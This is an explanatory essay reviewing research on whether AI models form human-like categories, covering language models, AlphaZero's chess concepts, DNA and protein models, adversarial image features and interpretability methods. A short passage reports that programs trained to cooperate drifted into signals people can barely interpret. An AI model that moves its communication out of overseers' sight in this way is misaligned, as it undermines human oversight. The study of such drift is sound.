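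The categories come from training. In OLMo-7B, a model whose developers saved copies as it learned, agreement with people rose from almost zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps.

Shani and colleagues found much less agreement between models and people about which members of a category are typical. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. The researchers compared such ratings with the similarity between a model's lists for "robin" and "bird". The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models of the kind that chatbots use. However, comparing a member's list with the list for the category's name may be a poor way to measure typicality. Xu and colleagues found that Llama's activations could predict people's ratings of animals by speed, and similar ratings, with a correlation above 0.5 in 48 of 52 cases.

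The study's main claim is that models compress more than people do. Its measure adds up two costs of dividing a set of items $X$ into clusters $C$:

$$\mathcal L=I(X;C)+\beta\,D$$

$I(X;C)$ is the number of bits of information that an item's cluster gives about which item it is, and $D$ is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its cluster. The study used a weight of $\beta=1$. Splitting eight plants into two groups of four gives $I(X;C)=\log_2 8-\log_2 4=1$ bit, and splitting them into four pairs gives 2 bits. The four pairs are therefore better than the two groups only if they reduce $D$ by more than 1.

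The models' clusters had a lower total than people's categories for every number of clusters that Shani and colleagues tried. The researchers conclude that models favour statistical efficiency, while people keep extra detail that helps with flexible reasoning. But part of this difference probably comes from the method. The researchers formed the models' clusters with k-means, a standard procedure that chooses groups so as to make $D$ small, and people didn't form categories such as "furniture" for that purpose. The result therefore doesn't establish that the models themselves divide things more economically than people.

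### Correct definitions, failed use

We usually assume that people who can define a concept correctly can also use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa et al., 2025) explains why this assumption works for people. There are countless ways to misunderstand a haiku, but people make only a few kinds of mistake. Someone who thinks the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong, so a few well-chosen questions are enough to expose the error. The same questions are a valid test for a language model only if it makes the same kinds of mistake as people.

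The researchers tested this with seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40 per cent of the time to produce an example that met set conditions, and 40 per cent of the time to edit one as asked. When they had to decide whether something was an example, about 27 per cent of their answers were wrong (a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is as bad as guessing). GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

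These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. None of the concepts was a physical object, and some failures may be specific to the subjects tested. Rhyme, for example, depends on sound, which spelling represents poorly. Even so, the study is another reason not to treat a model's definition of "tree" as evidence about its internal categories.

### Abstract words in newer models

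Models from 2026 still differ greatly from people on abstract words. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They gave the models a task from an earlier experiment, in which people saw abstract nouns, such as "justice", and listed the properties or situations that came to mind. Another language model then sorted the answers into four types: things one can sense or do, feelings and inner states, social matters, and word associations.

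The models gave many more word associations and far fewer feelings than people did. Across 293 nouns, the best model's mix of answers had an average correlation of 0.37 with people's, while two groups of people had a correlation of about 0.97 with each other. This comparison may overstate the gap, since ten runs of one model are not much like a crowd of different people. A second experiment with 236 words gave 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people. Larger models weren't reliably closer to people, and the three leading models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

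The models did much better when the question named the dimension. When asked to rate how strongly a noun relates to emotion, colour or morality, for example, the best model reached a correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, against about 0.89 for people. Chlapanis and colleagues also found features inside Gemma models that followed some of these dimensions, and strengthening one produced more answers of the matching type. So the models have some of the information but don't bring it up as people do. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) likewise reports that larger models come closer to people, but unevenly. The models differed from people most on animacy, or how alive something is, among ten dimensions of meaning.

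The result about abstract words suggests that a model can get its categories from human writing without ending up with human categories, because writing is only a partial record of how people think. Captions, for example, may leave out how a cosy café feels. A model can still learn from them which words go with "cosy", but the category it forms, though drawn entirely from human text, may not match anyone's concept very well.

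### Inherited categories or recorded structure?

A model's "tree" could resemble ours because the model copied a category that people had already made, or because people's writing records regularities among plants and the model learned them from that writing.

The best evidence for the second explanation is that models trained on text agree with people who are looking at pictures. Llama's activations also helped predict brain activity in people viewing photographs of the objects. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that Du and colleagues' results show the same kind of structure as findings on children's concepts, brain recordings and smell. But the people in these experiments had learned the word "tree" as well as seen trees, and their language may have shaped how they sorted the pictures. Du and colleagues also tested an image network trained without text, and it formed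 hardly any semantic dimensions, such as food or animals.

Disagreements between models and people are more informative than agreements. Models don't group things by colour and texture as people do, though they should if they picked up whatever regularities exist. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports this gap in ratings of about 4,442 words. A model's categories evidently depend on what people bother to write down. Writers seldom mention that trees are green, for example, because readers can take it for granted.

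Writers choose which features of a tree to mention, but they don't invent those features. A Danish forester and a French botanist who have never read each other will both mention roots because both have dealt with plants that have them, whereas two strangers will agree about a dragon's wings only because they have heard the same stories. Since so much writing about trees has independent sources, the plants themselves are the most likely reason it mentions trunks, leaves and roots together. However, a language model can't easily distinguish independent agreement from copying, and it would learn "dragon" in the same way as "tree".

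The centre of a language model's "tree" category probably comes from the plants themselves, through people's descriptions of them. The category's edges, such as whether a palm counts as a tree and whether the roots are included, depend more on the training text. The model's "vibe" category is likely to depend even more on habits of wording, because a vibe depends more on feelings that people leave out of their writing.

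## What objects form in networks that learn without human language?

If a network that has never processed human writing develops a category that people also have, habits of wording can't be the reason. Researchers have looked for familiar categories in networks trained on chess self-play, DNA and proteins. None of these networks has received a picture or description of a tree, but they are a better test of the origin reading than language models are, because that reading requires an object that didn't arise from any human concept.

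### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with random weights and no human games. Its network turns a position into a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these numbers to explore how the game could continue. Training then adjusts the network to predict the results of the games and the moves that the search favours.

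In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used linear probes to look for human concepts in the network's activations. They defined a concept as any formula that assigns a number to a chess position. Some formulas came from Stockfish 8, a chess program with hand-written rules for judging things such as king safety and threats. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on others.

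Probes can succeed even if a network has learned nothing, so the researchers included several controls. A probe trained on random labels scored zero. For many concepts, probes scored low when applied to the raw board or an untrained AlphaZero, and scores began to rise quickly after about 32,000 of the million training steps. According to the longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), probes of layers beyond the tenth could eventually explain more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. A second training run gave similar results.

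The values of the pieces are the clearest match. Beginners learn that a queen is worth about nine pawns, and a knight or a bishop about three. These values aren't in the rules; players worked them out from experience. To see whether AlphaZero had arrived at similar ones, McGrath and colleagues predicted its estimate of the result, $v$, from piece counts alone:

$$\hat v=\tanh(w_P d_P+w_N d_N+w_B d_B+w_R d_R+w_Q d_Q+b)$$

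Each $d$ is the number of extra pawns, knights, bishops, rooks or queens a player has, and tanh squeezes the total to between −1 and 1. Dividing each weight $w$ by the weight for a pawn gives the piece's value in pawns. After 128,000 training steps, these values were close to the ones players accept. Because the equation predicts the network's output, this match is some evidence that AlphaZero uses the values and doesn't just contain the information.

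Other concepts matched less well. Probes did badly on several concepts about pawns, and Stockfish's score for threats became easier and then harder to read from the activations as AlphaZero improved. When a probe predicted Stockfish's overall score, the 12 largest errors in White's favor all came from positions where White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search plays out exchanges before scoring them. AlphaZero's network seems to have a measure of who is winning that is similar to Stockfish's but not identical.

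A probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies a concept, which is hard to rule out because changing one feature of a chess position usually changes others. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

Networks from different training runs differed much more in their openings than in their concepts. In the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, many players consider two of Black's replies on the third move equally good. In two of four runs, the network gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and in the other two it gave the other reply almost as much. The preference for one reply over the other therefore seems to have been due to chance. Piece values, which matter in almost every game, were similar in the three runs for which the researchers estimated them.

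People still shaped what AlphaZero could learn, because they invented chess and its rules. Its input also records the positions of each side's pieces separately by type, so AlphaZero didn't have to discover the category "bishop", whereas a network that learns about trees from raw images isn't given the category "tree". And since AlphaZero and human players both try to win, their agreement isn't evidence against Harwood's objection that systems share abstractions only if they have similar goals.

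McGrath and colleagues mostly searched for concepts they had chosen in advance. They also tried a method that splits activations into a few additive parts without using labels. Some of these parts were interpretable, but most of those in the later layers remain unexplained.

### Concepts missing from human games

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started from AlphaZero's choices instead of a list of concepts. In a given position, AlphaZero's search compares many possible lines of play. The researchers took the line it chose and a worse one, and looked for a vector $v$ that gives the activations of the chosen line, $z_t^+$, a higher score after every move $t$ than those of the rejected line, $z_t^-$:

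$$\min\lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\ge v\cdot z_t^-\ \text{ for every }t$$

Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the sizes of the numbers in $v$, favours vectors that use few of the activations. Suppose there are only three activations, and the chosen line exceeds the rejected one by (4, 1, 0) after one move, (2, −1, 1) after two and (3, 0, −1) after three. Only the first activation is higher every time. If the chosen line has to score at least 1 point more at each step, the smallest solution is (0.5, 0, 0). (Without some such margin, a vector of zeros would do.)

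Many of the vectors found this way apply to only one position or represent something players already know, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two stages. They first looked for other positions in which the same vector separates good lines from bad ones. They used some of these positions to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely picked the same moves as the final version, and checked whether it improved on the rest. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the vectors.

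The second stage tested whether a vector was new to people. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from the main patterns in AlphaZero's activations, first for positions from AlphaZero's own games and then for those from grandmasters' games. They kept only the vectors that the patterns from AlphaZero's games rebuilt more accurately, which removed 27.1 per cent of those remaining. About 17 in every thousand vectors would survive both stages.

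Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the surviving concepts without being given names or descriptions for them. They tried puzzles for each concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. Their scores improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

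Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which looks too small because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for this mix of gains and losses. The researchers also acknowledge that the grandmasters may have just learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that practised on random positions from AlphaZero's games could have tested this.

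In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved it further forward to provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough to justify a queen sacrifice a few moves later. Without that weakness, White would be losing. In another puzzle for the same concept, a grandmaster called an idea "not natural". Schut and colleagues concede it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common.

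These concepts meet part of the definition of an object in a model, since the same vector applies to many positions. Training the earlier AlphaZero shows that the example positions are informative, but not that AlphaZero uses the vector when it picks a move. The novelty test could also count an idea as new to grandmasters who understand it but seldom reach positions where they can use it.

The researchers found the structure before they knew what it was, but they had already defined a concept as a single direction that explains a plan.

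### Ancestry in a model of DNA

Unlike the games AlphaZero learned, DNA is not a human invention. Evo 2 is a large network that learned to predict the next letter, or base, in DNA sequences. *With Evo 2, AI Can Model And Design The Genetic Code* (Cowing, 2026) reports that the network's training data came from more than 100,000 species. Knowing which species a sequence belongs to would help with this task, because species differ in how often they use certain combinations of bases. Species is therefore a latent variable that training could lead the network to infer, although the sequences contain no words for it.

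*Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025), from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of networks, describes a search for such a variable. The researchers used more than 2,400 species of bacteria whose evolutionary relationships biologists had already worked out by comparing 120 genes. They ran random stretches of each species' DNA through Evo 2 and averaged the activations from one layer. Random sampling mattered because near-identical sequences would have produced similar activations whatever Evo 2 had learned about species.

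They then measured the distance between species in two ways. For the first, they linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route between any two species along these links. The route lengths rose roughly in line with evolutionary distance. The main exceptions involved an order of bacteria with unusually small genomes and no cell walls.

For the second, they trained a transformation that reduced the activations to ten numbers per species, so that similarity between these numbers would match evolutionary distance. The correlation was 0.98, and it was still about 0.9 for whole branches of related species left out of training.

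The researchers knew what they were looking for in both cases. With the first method, they used the known relationships mainly to check the result, although they had chosen the layer because probes for biological groups worked best there. They fitted the second method to the known answer, which makes it close to a probe.

It is less clear that Evo 2 represents ancestry itself. If the bases G and C make up 65 per cent of one species' DNA and 40 per cent of another's, a network could tell the two species apart without any information about their ancestors, because a stretch of 2,000 bases is enough to estimate either figure to within about two percentage points. Related species tend to have similar proportions, so the distances between species would still roughly reflect how closely they are related. Averaging over random stretches doesn't remove this effect, because the proportions are a property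 of the whole genome.

Goodfire found preliminary evidence for this explanation. Counts of combinations of up to four bases predicted the ten numbers with a correlation of about 0.9. A better test would use distant relatives with similar proportions of bases and close relatives with different proportions. If Evo 2 still grouped them by ancestry, the proportions couldn't be the whole explanation.

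*Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* reports that existing protein models consistently fail to recover evolutionary relationships on a new benchmark, even when they are good at predicting hidden parts of a sequence. The paper also presents a rival model trained to recover these relationships. Its test uses proteins rather than whole genomes, so it doesn't directly contradict Goodfire's result, but it suggests that a network can predict biological sequences well without representing ancestry.

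Other human choices affect the result. Biologists decided which organisms to sequence, and Goodfire tested only bacteria. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer*, a tool for exploring features that a sparse autoencoder found in Evo models, displays features that correspond to known genomic concepts. It therefore can't show how much of the models' ontology matches no known genomic concept.

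### Features that match nothing on the experts' list

Studies of protein models deal with unmatched features more directly. A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) explains that the model ESM-2 learned by predicting the amino acids that its developers had hidden, about 15 per cent of each chain. Researchers call it a protein language model, but its training included neither human language nor the proteins' shapes. Its activations still contain information about which parts of a chain touch when the protein folds.

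ESM-2 may predict which amino acids touch without working out how proteins fold. Goodfire cites research by Zhang and colleagues which found that protein models make these predictions from memorised local patterns, not from a full understanding of the folded protein. The patterns come from evolution. If two amino acids touch, a change in one often makes a change in the other more likely to survive, so the two tend to change together across related proteins.

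*InterPLM* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from ESM-2 without labels, then compared them with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins that experts have annotated. The concepts include binding sites, where a protein attaches to other molecules. When the researchers gave ESM-2 random weights, hundreds of features still responded to particular amino acids, but none matched any concept, so the matches in the trained model must depend on what it learned.

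*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) repeated the comparison with 476 concepts and counted a match if the F1 score was above 0.5. This score combines precision $P$, the share of a feature's activity that falls on the concept, with recall $R$, the share of the concept that the feature picks out:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Features in an ESM-2 model with eight million parameters matched 72 or 95 of the experts' concepts, depending on the type of autoencoder. Features in a larger ESM-2 model, with three billion parameters, matched 233, though more than half of the concepts still had no match.

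Most features had no match either. The larger model's dictionaries each contained 20,480 features but produced at most 2,677 matching pairs of a feature and a concept. Even if every pair involved a different feature, at least 87 per cent of the features matched no concept on the list.

That finding has more ordinary explanations than a large store of alien categories. *InterPLM* reports that features are often much more specific than the experts' concepts. A feature that responds to a third of the proteins with some binding site, and to nothing else, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 score is exactly 0.5, just too low to count as a match. In the same way, a perfect feature for oaks could fail to match "tree".

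The experts' list also leaves out things that biologists know. One group of features in *InterPLM* had no Swiss-Prot label, but the researchers recognised it as glycosyltransferases, a family of enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Other unmatched features may come from the autoencoder, as some do in language models. It is hard to say how many unmatched features these explanations don't cover.

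A different way of matching features to human concepts can leave none unmatched. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes a dictionary of 16,384 features for another protein model, ESMC. A system of several GPT-5 agents wrote a biological description for every feature. These descriptions don't show that every feature corresponds to a human concept, since automatic descriptions can sound plausible even for features of untrained networks.

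In these studies, researchers found the features first and named them afterwards. *ProtSAE* (2025) instead uses expert annotations to train the autoencoder. This may give clearer features, but it can't show that the experts' categories would have emerged without the annotations. People also influence the data used to train the autoencoders. In the study with geometric annotations, for example, each large family of near-identical proteins contributed at most one member. Including every member would have rewarded the autoencoder for learning more about those families.

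### Natural kinds, but whose world?

The protein results are the best evidence of the three for natural kinds. A binding site fits Boyd's account well, because natural selection keeps its features together by removing organisms in which it stops working. ESM-2 learned some of the same categories that experts identified, although the experts also used laboratory experiments and the shapes of proteins. The match is partial, but neither shared wording nor a shared goal easily explains it.

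If the pattern in the DNA results also held for plants, a network trained on plant DNA would arrange plants by ancestry, with oaks nearer to strawberries than to palms. This is a natural way of sorting plants, but the network might have no object for trees unless similar DNA changes had occurred in lineages that became tall separately. The lack of a tree object would support Dupré's view that real classifications can cut across one another. It would also mean that the natural kinds a network learns depend on which part of the world its training data covers.

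A network would probably need images, or some other record of how plants grow, to form our category "tree". Photographs without captions are the obvious source, although people choose what to photograph. Automatic cameras that take pictures at fixed times and places would reduce that selection. Du and colleagues tested an image network trained without text and found that it formed hardly any semantic dimensions, but Räz's example of an apparent airplane detector shows that a network can form an object category nobody labelled.

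Vibes are harder for networks like these to learn. Goodfire aptly compares the patterns in a species' DNA to an author's writing style. Like the Kafkaesque quality of a novel, a genome's style is spread over the whole and recognisable from many of its parts. A network can therefore learn this kind of diffuse pattern without human language. But a genome's style comes from mutation and natural selection, whereas a café's vibe depends on what its owner and customers expect. Chess positions and biological sequences contain no trace of those expectations, so finding no "cosy" in AlphaZero or ESM-2 would not be evidence for or against cosiness being a natural category.

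## Could a model hold an object that no person can express?

Many features of protein models match no concept on the experts' lists, but biologists recognised some of them as soon as they looked. The content reading needs something stronger, an object that represents something no human concept matches. Pierucci and colleagues call such an object a xeno-representation, from the Greek for "foreign". If $M$ is the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, and $H$ is the part of it that people can adequately relate to their own concepts, the xeno-representations are what remains:

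$$X=M\setminus H$$

Their paper, published in September 2026, proposes a way to search for members of $X$ but doesn't report finding any.

### Finding a distinction without interpreting it

The proposal is to identify a distinction by its place and effects in the model, and to treat interpreting what it represents as a separate task. Researchers usually do both together. Similarly, biologists can describe the rhythm and tempo of sperm whale clicks in detail, but they don't know what most of that structure is for.

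Pierucci and colleagues also offer a counting argument. Three units that are each on or off have 8 possible states, and every subset of those states is a possible distinction, so there are $2^8=256$ distinctions. If activations could take any real value, there would be more distinctions than finite descriptions, so some distinctions would have no finite description. Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so every distinction can be described in principle, but most descriptions would be impractically long.

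The argument is valid, but we can learn little from it about trained models, which use hardly any of these distinctions. A wood with 300 plants has $2^{300}$ possible groups of plants, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but that doesn't show that it contains kinds of plant no person can express. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether $X$ has any members.

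They require a candidate to recur across many contexts and affect the model's computation or behaviour, as any object in a model must. Descriptions of it must also stay weak or unstable while the structure stays the same. They recommend comparing each alteration with a random one of the same size, and testing its effects on data that wasn't used to find the candidate.

The condition about descriptions is the hardest to judge. A description can fail because the system writing it is poor, or because a sparse autoencoder has produced an awkward feature, such as a "tree" feature that stays inactive on oaks. Pierucci and colleagues concede that a candidate may later turn out to have an ordinary meaning. They also suggest that researchers keep finding familiar concepts because their tools look for them. That would explain why nobody has found a xeno-representation, but it isn't evidence that any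 exist.

Their examples are hypothetical, and some are easier to express than others. One is a pattern that makes distant words more likely to share a letter, which is odd but can be stated in one sentence. Another is an object that is active for a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that avoids the expected ending, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Violated expectation" roughly describes these cases, but the model might group them by a more exact property.

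### Patterns in pictures that people can't see

The best real candidates are several years old and come from image networks. Suppose someone wants to tell photographs of trees from photographs of pylons, each with 10,000 pixels whose brightness varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. In the tree photographs, a fixed scattering of half the pixels is brighter by 0.02 on average, and the other half is darker by 0.02. The pylon photographs have the reverse pattern. Nobody could see this difference. But a network that averages all the pixels, after reversing the sign of the second half, gets about 0.02 for trees and −0.02 for pylons, with a random error of only 0.01, so it is right about 98 per cent of the time.

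The pattern is also easy to reverse. Changing every pixel by 0.04, still far too little to notice, makes the network take a tree for a pylon. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call such a feature useful but non-robust. Let $y$ be 1 for trees and −1 for pylons, and rescale the feature $f$ to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if the first of these quantities is positive, and robust if the second is too:

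$$\mathbb E[\,y\,f(x)\,],\qquad \mathbb E\big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is any change within the permitted size. In the example, the two values are 0.89 and −0.89.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training picture until a trained network put it in another class, then relabelled the picture with that class. To a person, the new collection looked like normal pictures with wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

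| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10 per cent. The 43.7 per cent in the last row is the most surprising result. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that relies on what people can see should learn to call dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. It could reach that score only by using something else in the pictures.

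Networks with different designs seem to pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on the altered pictures, and the designs that learned more from them were also more easily fooled by alterations made for the original network. People may be able to see these patterns to some extent. Buckner describes an experiment by Zhou and Firestone in which people shown such misleading images guessed the network's labels well above chance, although the images were made by several methods and not all were subtly altered photographs.

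Later work narrowed the claim. Eric Wallace objected that the second network could have picked up knowledge from the first network, which chose the alterations. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that only the non-robust features could have carried that knowledge. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that these features were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of a picture, and concludes that they resemble shortcuts for one type of training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes alterations that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights. These bugs aren't candidates for an object that no person can express, because they don't correspond to anything in the data.

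Even the useful patterns are only partly alien to people. The network's category is still roughly "cat", but the network recognizes it by a cue that people lack. If that cue counts as an object in its own right, it is one that nobody had a concept of before the experiment.

### Signal, noise or artefact?

Ilyas and colleagues treat these patterns as part of the data, while critics have called them noise. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that deep learning needs a theory of a third possibility, artefacts. Artefacts are systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world.

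The Doppler effect is his simplest example. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, and a naive listener might conclude that the horn had changed. Someone who understands the effect can use it to measure speed, as weather forecasters do. An artefact misleads people until they know its source, after which it can be good evidence.

Buckner gives a more technical example, the Gibbs phenomenon. When you approximate a signal that jumps suddenly by adding smooth waves, the sum overshoots next to the jump. More waves make the overshoot narrower but never remove it. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height. In a heart recording, it could help someone time the beats but cause serious mistakes in setting a pacemaker's voltage.

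A non-robust cue for "cat" might be an artefact of this kind, a by-product of how networks process pictures that happens to predict the label. Buckner suggests checking this by applying many different methods to the same data, since a pattern that all of them find is less likely to be an artefact. The evidence so far is mixed. Networks with different designs share the patterns, but the 2023 result suggests that networks trained in other ways make little use of them.

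Buckner doesn't think the patterns must be artefacts. Many birds have four types of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that most people can't. The contrasts exist whether or not anyone sees them. He also admits that "artefact" is hard to define. If it means an unwanted pattern, the overshoot is an artefact for the person setting the pacemaker but not for the person timing the beats.

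### What a model can put into words

Language models offer another way to look for the inexpressible, which is to ask how much of their activity they can report. In July 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a study of this, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues). For each layer $\ell$, the researchers measured how a small change to the activation at one position $t$ alters the final layer there and at later positions $t'$, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

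$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Combining $J_\ell$ with the step that turns the last layer into predictions gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the "soccer" direction makes the model more likely to write "soccer", now or later. The J-space is the set of activations that are combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

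When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" was prominent in this readout just before the model answered "Soccer". After they swapped the "soccer" direction for "rugby", it answered "Rugby". They also split the activation patterns for many concepts into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of a pattern's variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the outside part.

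The J-space never explained more than 10 per cent of the total variation in activations. In the same experiment, about 93 per cent of the pattern for an ordinary, nameable concept also lay outside the J-space, so the unexplained variation is not necessarily inexpressible.

A test with grammar supports the same point. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for the next word of a passage that needed an adjective, it gave one, but "adjective" didn't appear in the readout. The label appeared when they asked which part of speech came next. So the model can use a distinction that people have a word for without holding it in a form it can report. The features outside the J-space were mostly of this type, handling syntax and bookkeeping. The boundary of the J-space depends on what the model is ready to put into words, which is a separate matter from what people could say about the model.

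The method also can't detect an inexpressible object directly, because it has one direction per token. "Prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in a text) shows up as two separate words, and a vibe might be spread thinly over "cosy", "dim", "slow" and twenty other words. At some positions the researchers couldn't make sense of the top words, and they don't know whether the cause is noise, concepts without a one-token name, or content they failed to recognise.

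When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, the model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions that need two silent steps of reasoning fell almost to zero. This suggests that any objects outside the J-space that nobody can express are more likely to affect automatic processing than deliberate reasoning. That is a guess, since Gurnee and colleagues say that their tool captures the reportable part only approximately.

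### New words for a model's categories

People who lack a word can invent one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines have different concepts and need new words to refer to each other's. They create a new word by adding a token to a language model's vocabulary and training only that token's starting list of numbers, using examples of the behaviour it should stand for. In their demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made them more varied.

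A follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), did the same for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, then asked the model what its new words meant. The researchers checked definitions by putting them in the prompt in place of the new words, and some produced the same behaviour. The model also proposed synonyms that looked wrong to people but still produced the behaviour, such as "lack" for a word used to request very short answers. An English word can apparently affect a model in a way that no English speaker would guess.

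These experiments show that a new word can steer a model, but the researchers chose the concepts, and one of them, "short", was already easy to express. For a better test, researchers would start with an internal pattern that nobody can label, train a word on the inputs where the pattern is strongest, and see whether people could learn to use the word. The closest example is the study of AlphaZero's unnamed chess concepts, in which grandmasters studied the concepts but had no new words to learn.

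Networks can also develop their own signals for communicating with each other. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Kottur and others in which pairs of programs became almost perfect at a shared task using signals that people could barely interpret. In another study they cite, programs that began by using human language drifted away from it once they were rewarded only for success at the task. But signals that people can't read can still refer to ordinary things, as messages in a secret code do.

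### Davidson's argument against untranslatable schemes

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that talk of wholly alien concepts made no sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he treats a conceptual scheme as something shared by people whose languages can be translated into each other. A completely different scheme would then belong to a language that nobody could translate into ours. But we would have no reason to think that some noises were a language unless we could work out some of what the speakers were saying.

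Davidson argued that we have no grasp of truth separate from translation, so he rejected the suggestion that the alien sentences might be true even though we can't translate them. For example, we explain what it is for the German sentence "Der Baum ist hoch" to be true by saying that it is true if and only if the tree is tall, and "the tree is tall" is a translation of the German.

The content reading, however, requires only partial failure, so some of a language model's categories can be familiar. Researchers could use those to map what surrounds an unfamiliar one.

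Davidson also considered partial failure. In his example, a ketch (a boat with two masts) sails past and a friend calls it a yawl, which is a similar boat with its rear mast further back. The friend may have misjudged where the mast is, or he may use the word "yawl" differently. To interpret him, we have to assume that he agrees with us about most things, and Davidson thought this left no clear line between a difference in concepts and a difference in beliefs. The same problem arises when someone denies that a palm is a tree.

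Researchers studying a network can get evidence that Davidson's interpreter lacks, because they can change one internal pattern, leave the rest alone, and see which outputs change. This can show that the network uses a distinction, whatever we call it. A follower of Davidson could still object that such a pattern is just a cause inside a machine, and that we aren't justified in saying it represents anything until we can say what. This objection is serious for Pierucci and colleagues' more remote examples, which researchers would know only by their effects. It is weaker for the invisible image patterns, because they carry information about something outside the network, such as whether a photograph shows a cat.

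### What nobody has named and what nobody could learn

Most of these candidates are things that no one has named yet. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "alien concepts" only for concepts that people could not understand even with effort, translation or a good explanation. It conjectures that few or none of these are vital to how networks behave, and calls this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It adds that research on the inner workings of networks seems to depend on some version of the conjecture, which gives researchers a motive to hope it is true but isn't evidence for it.

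Thomas Nagel argued the opposite in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagines a world whose people never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could never understand general relativity, but it would still be true of their world. We may be in the same position relative to some other mind. His example shows that unlearnable concepts are possible in principle, which is all he needed, but it gives no way to recognise one.

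Researchers could find out whether people can learn a concept by showing them many inputs, telling them each time whether the pattern was active, and then testing them on new inputs. If the participants did well, the concept would be learnable even if none of them could explain it. Grietzer thinks people share vibes this way. If the participants did badly, we would learn much less, because they might have needed more time or a better display.

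Nobody would learn the invisible pattern in the tree photographs by looking at them, but a display could let people use it. A program could average the pixels and light a lamp for "tree", and anyone could then sort photographs by the lamp, much as people use a Geiger counter to detect radiation. They still wouldn't have much of a concept, because a concept supports more than the one inference they could draw from the lamp. Physicists know how radiation is produced, what stops it and what it does to cells. To have that kind of concept of the pattern, people would need to know where it comes from, which is roughly what Buckner asks for.

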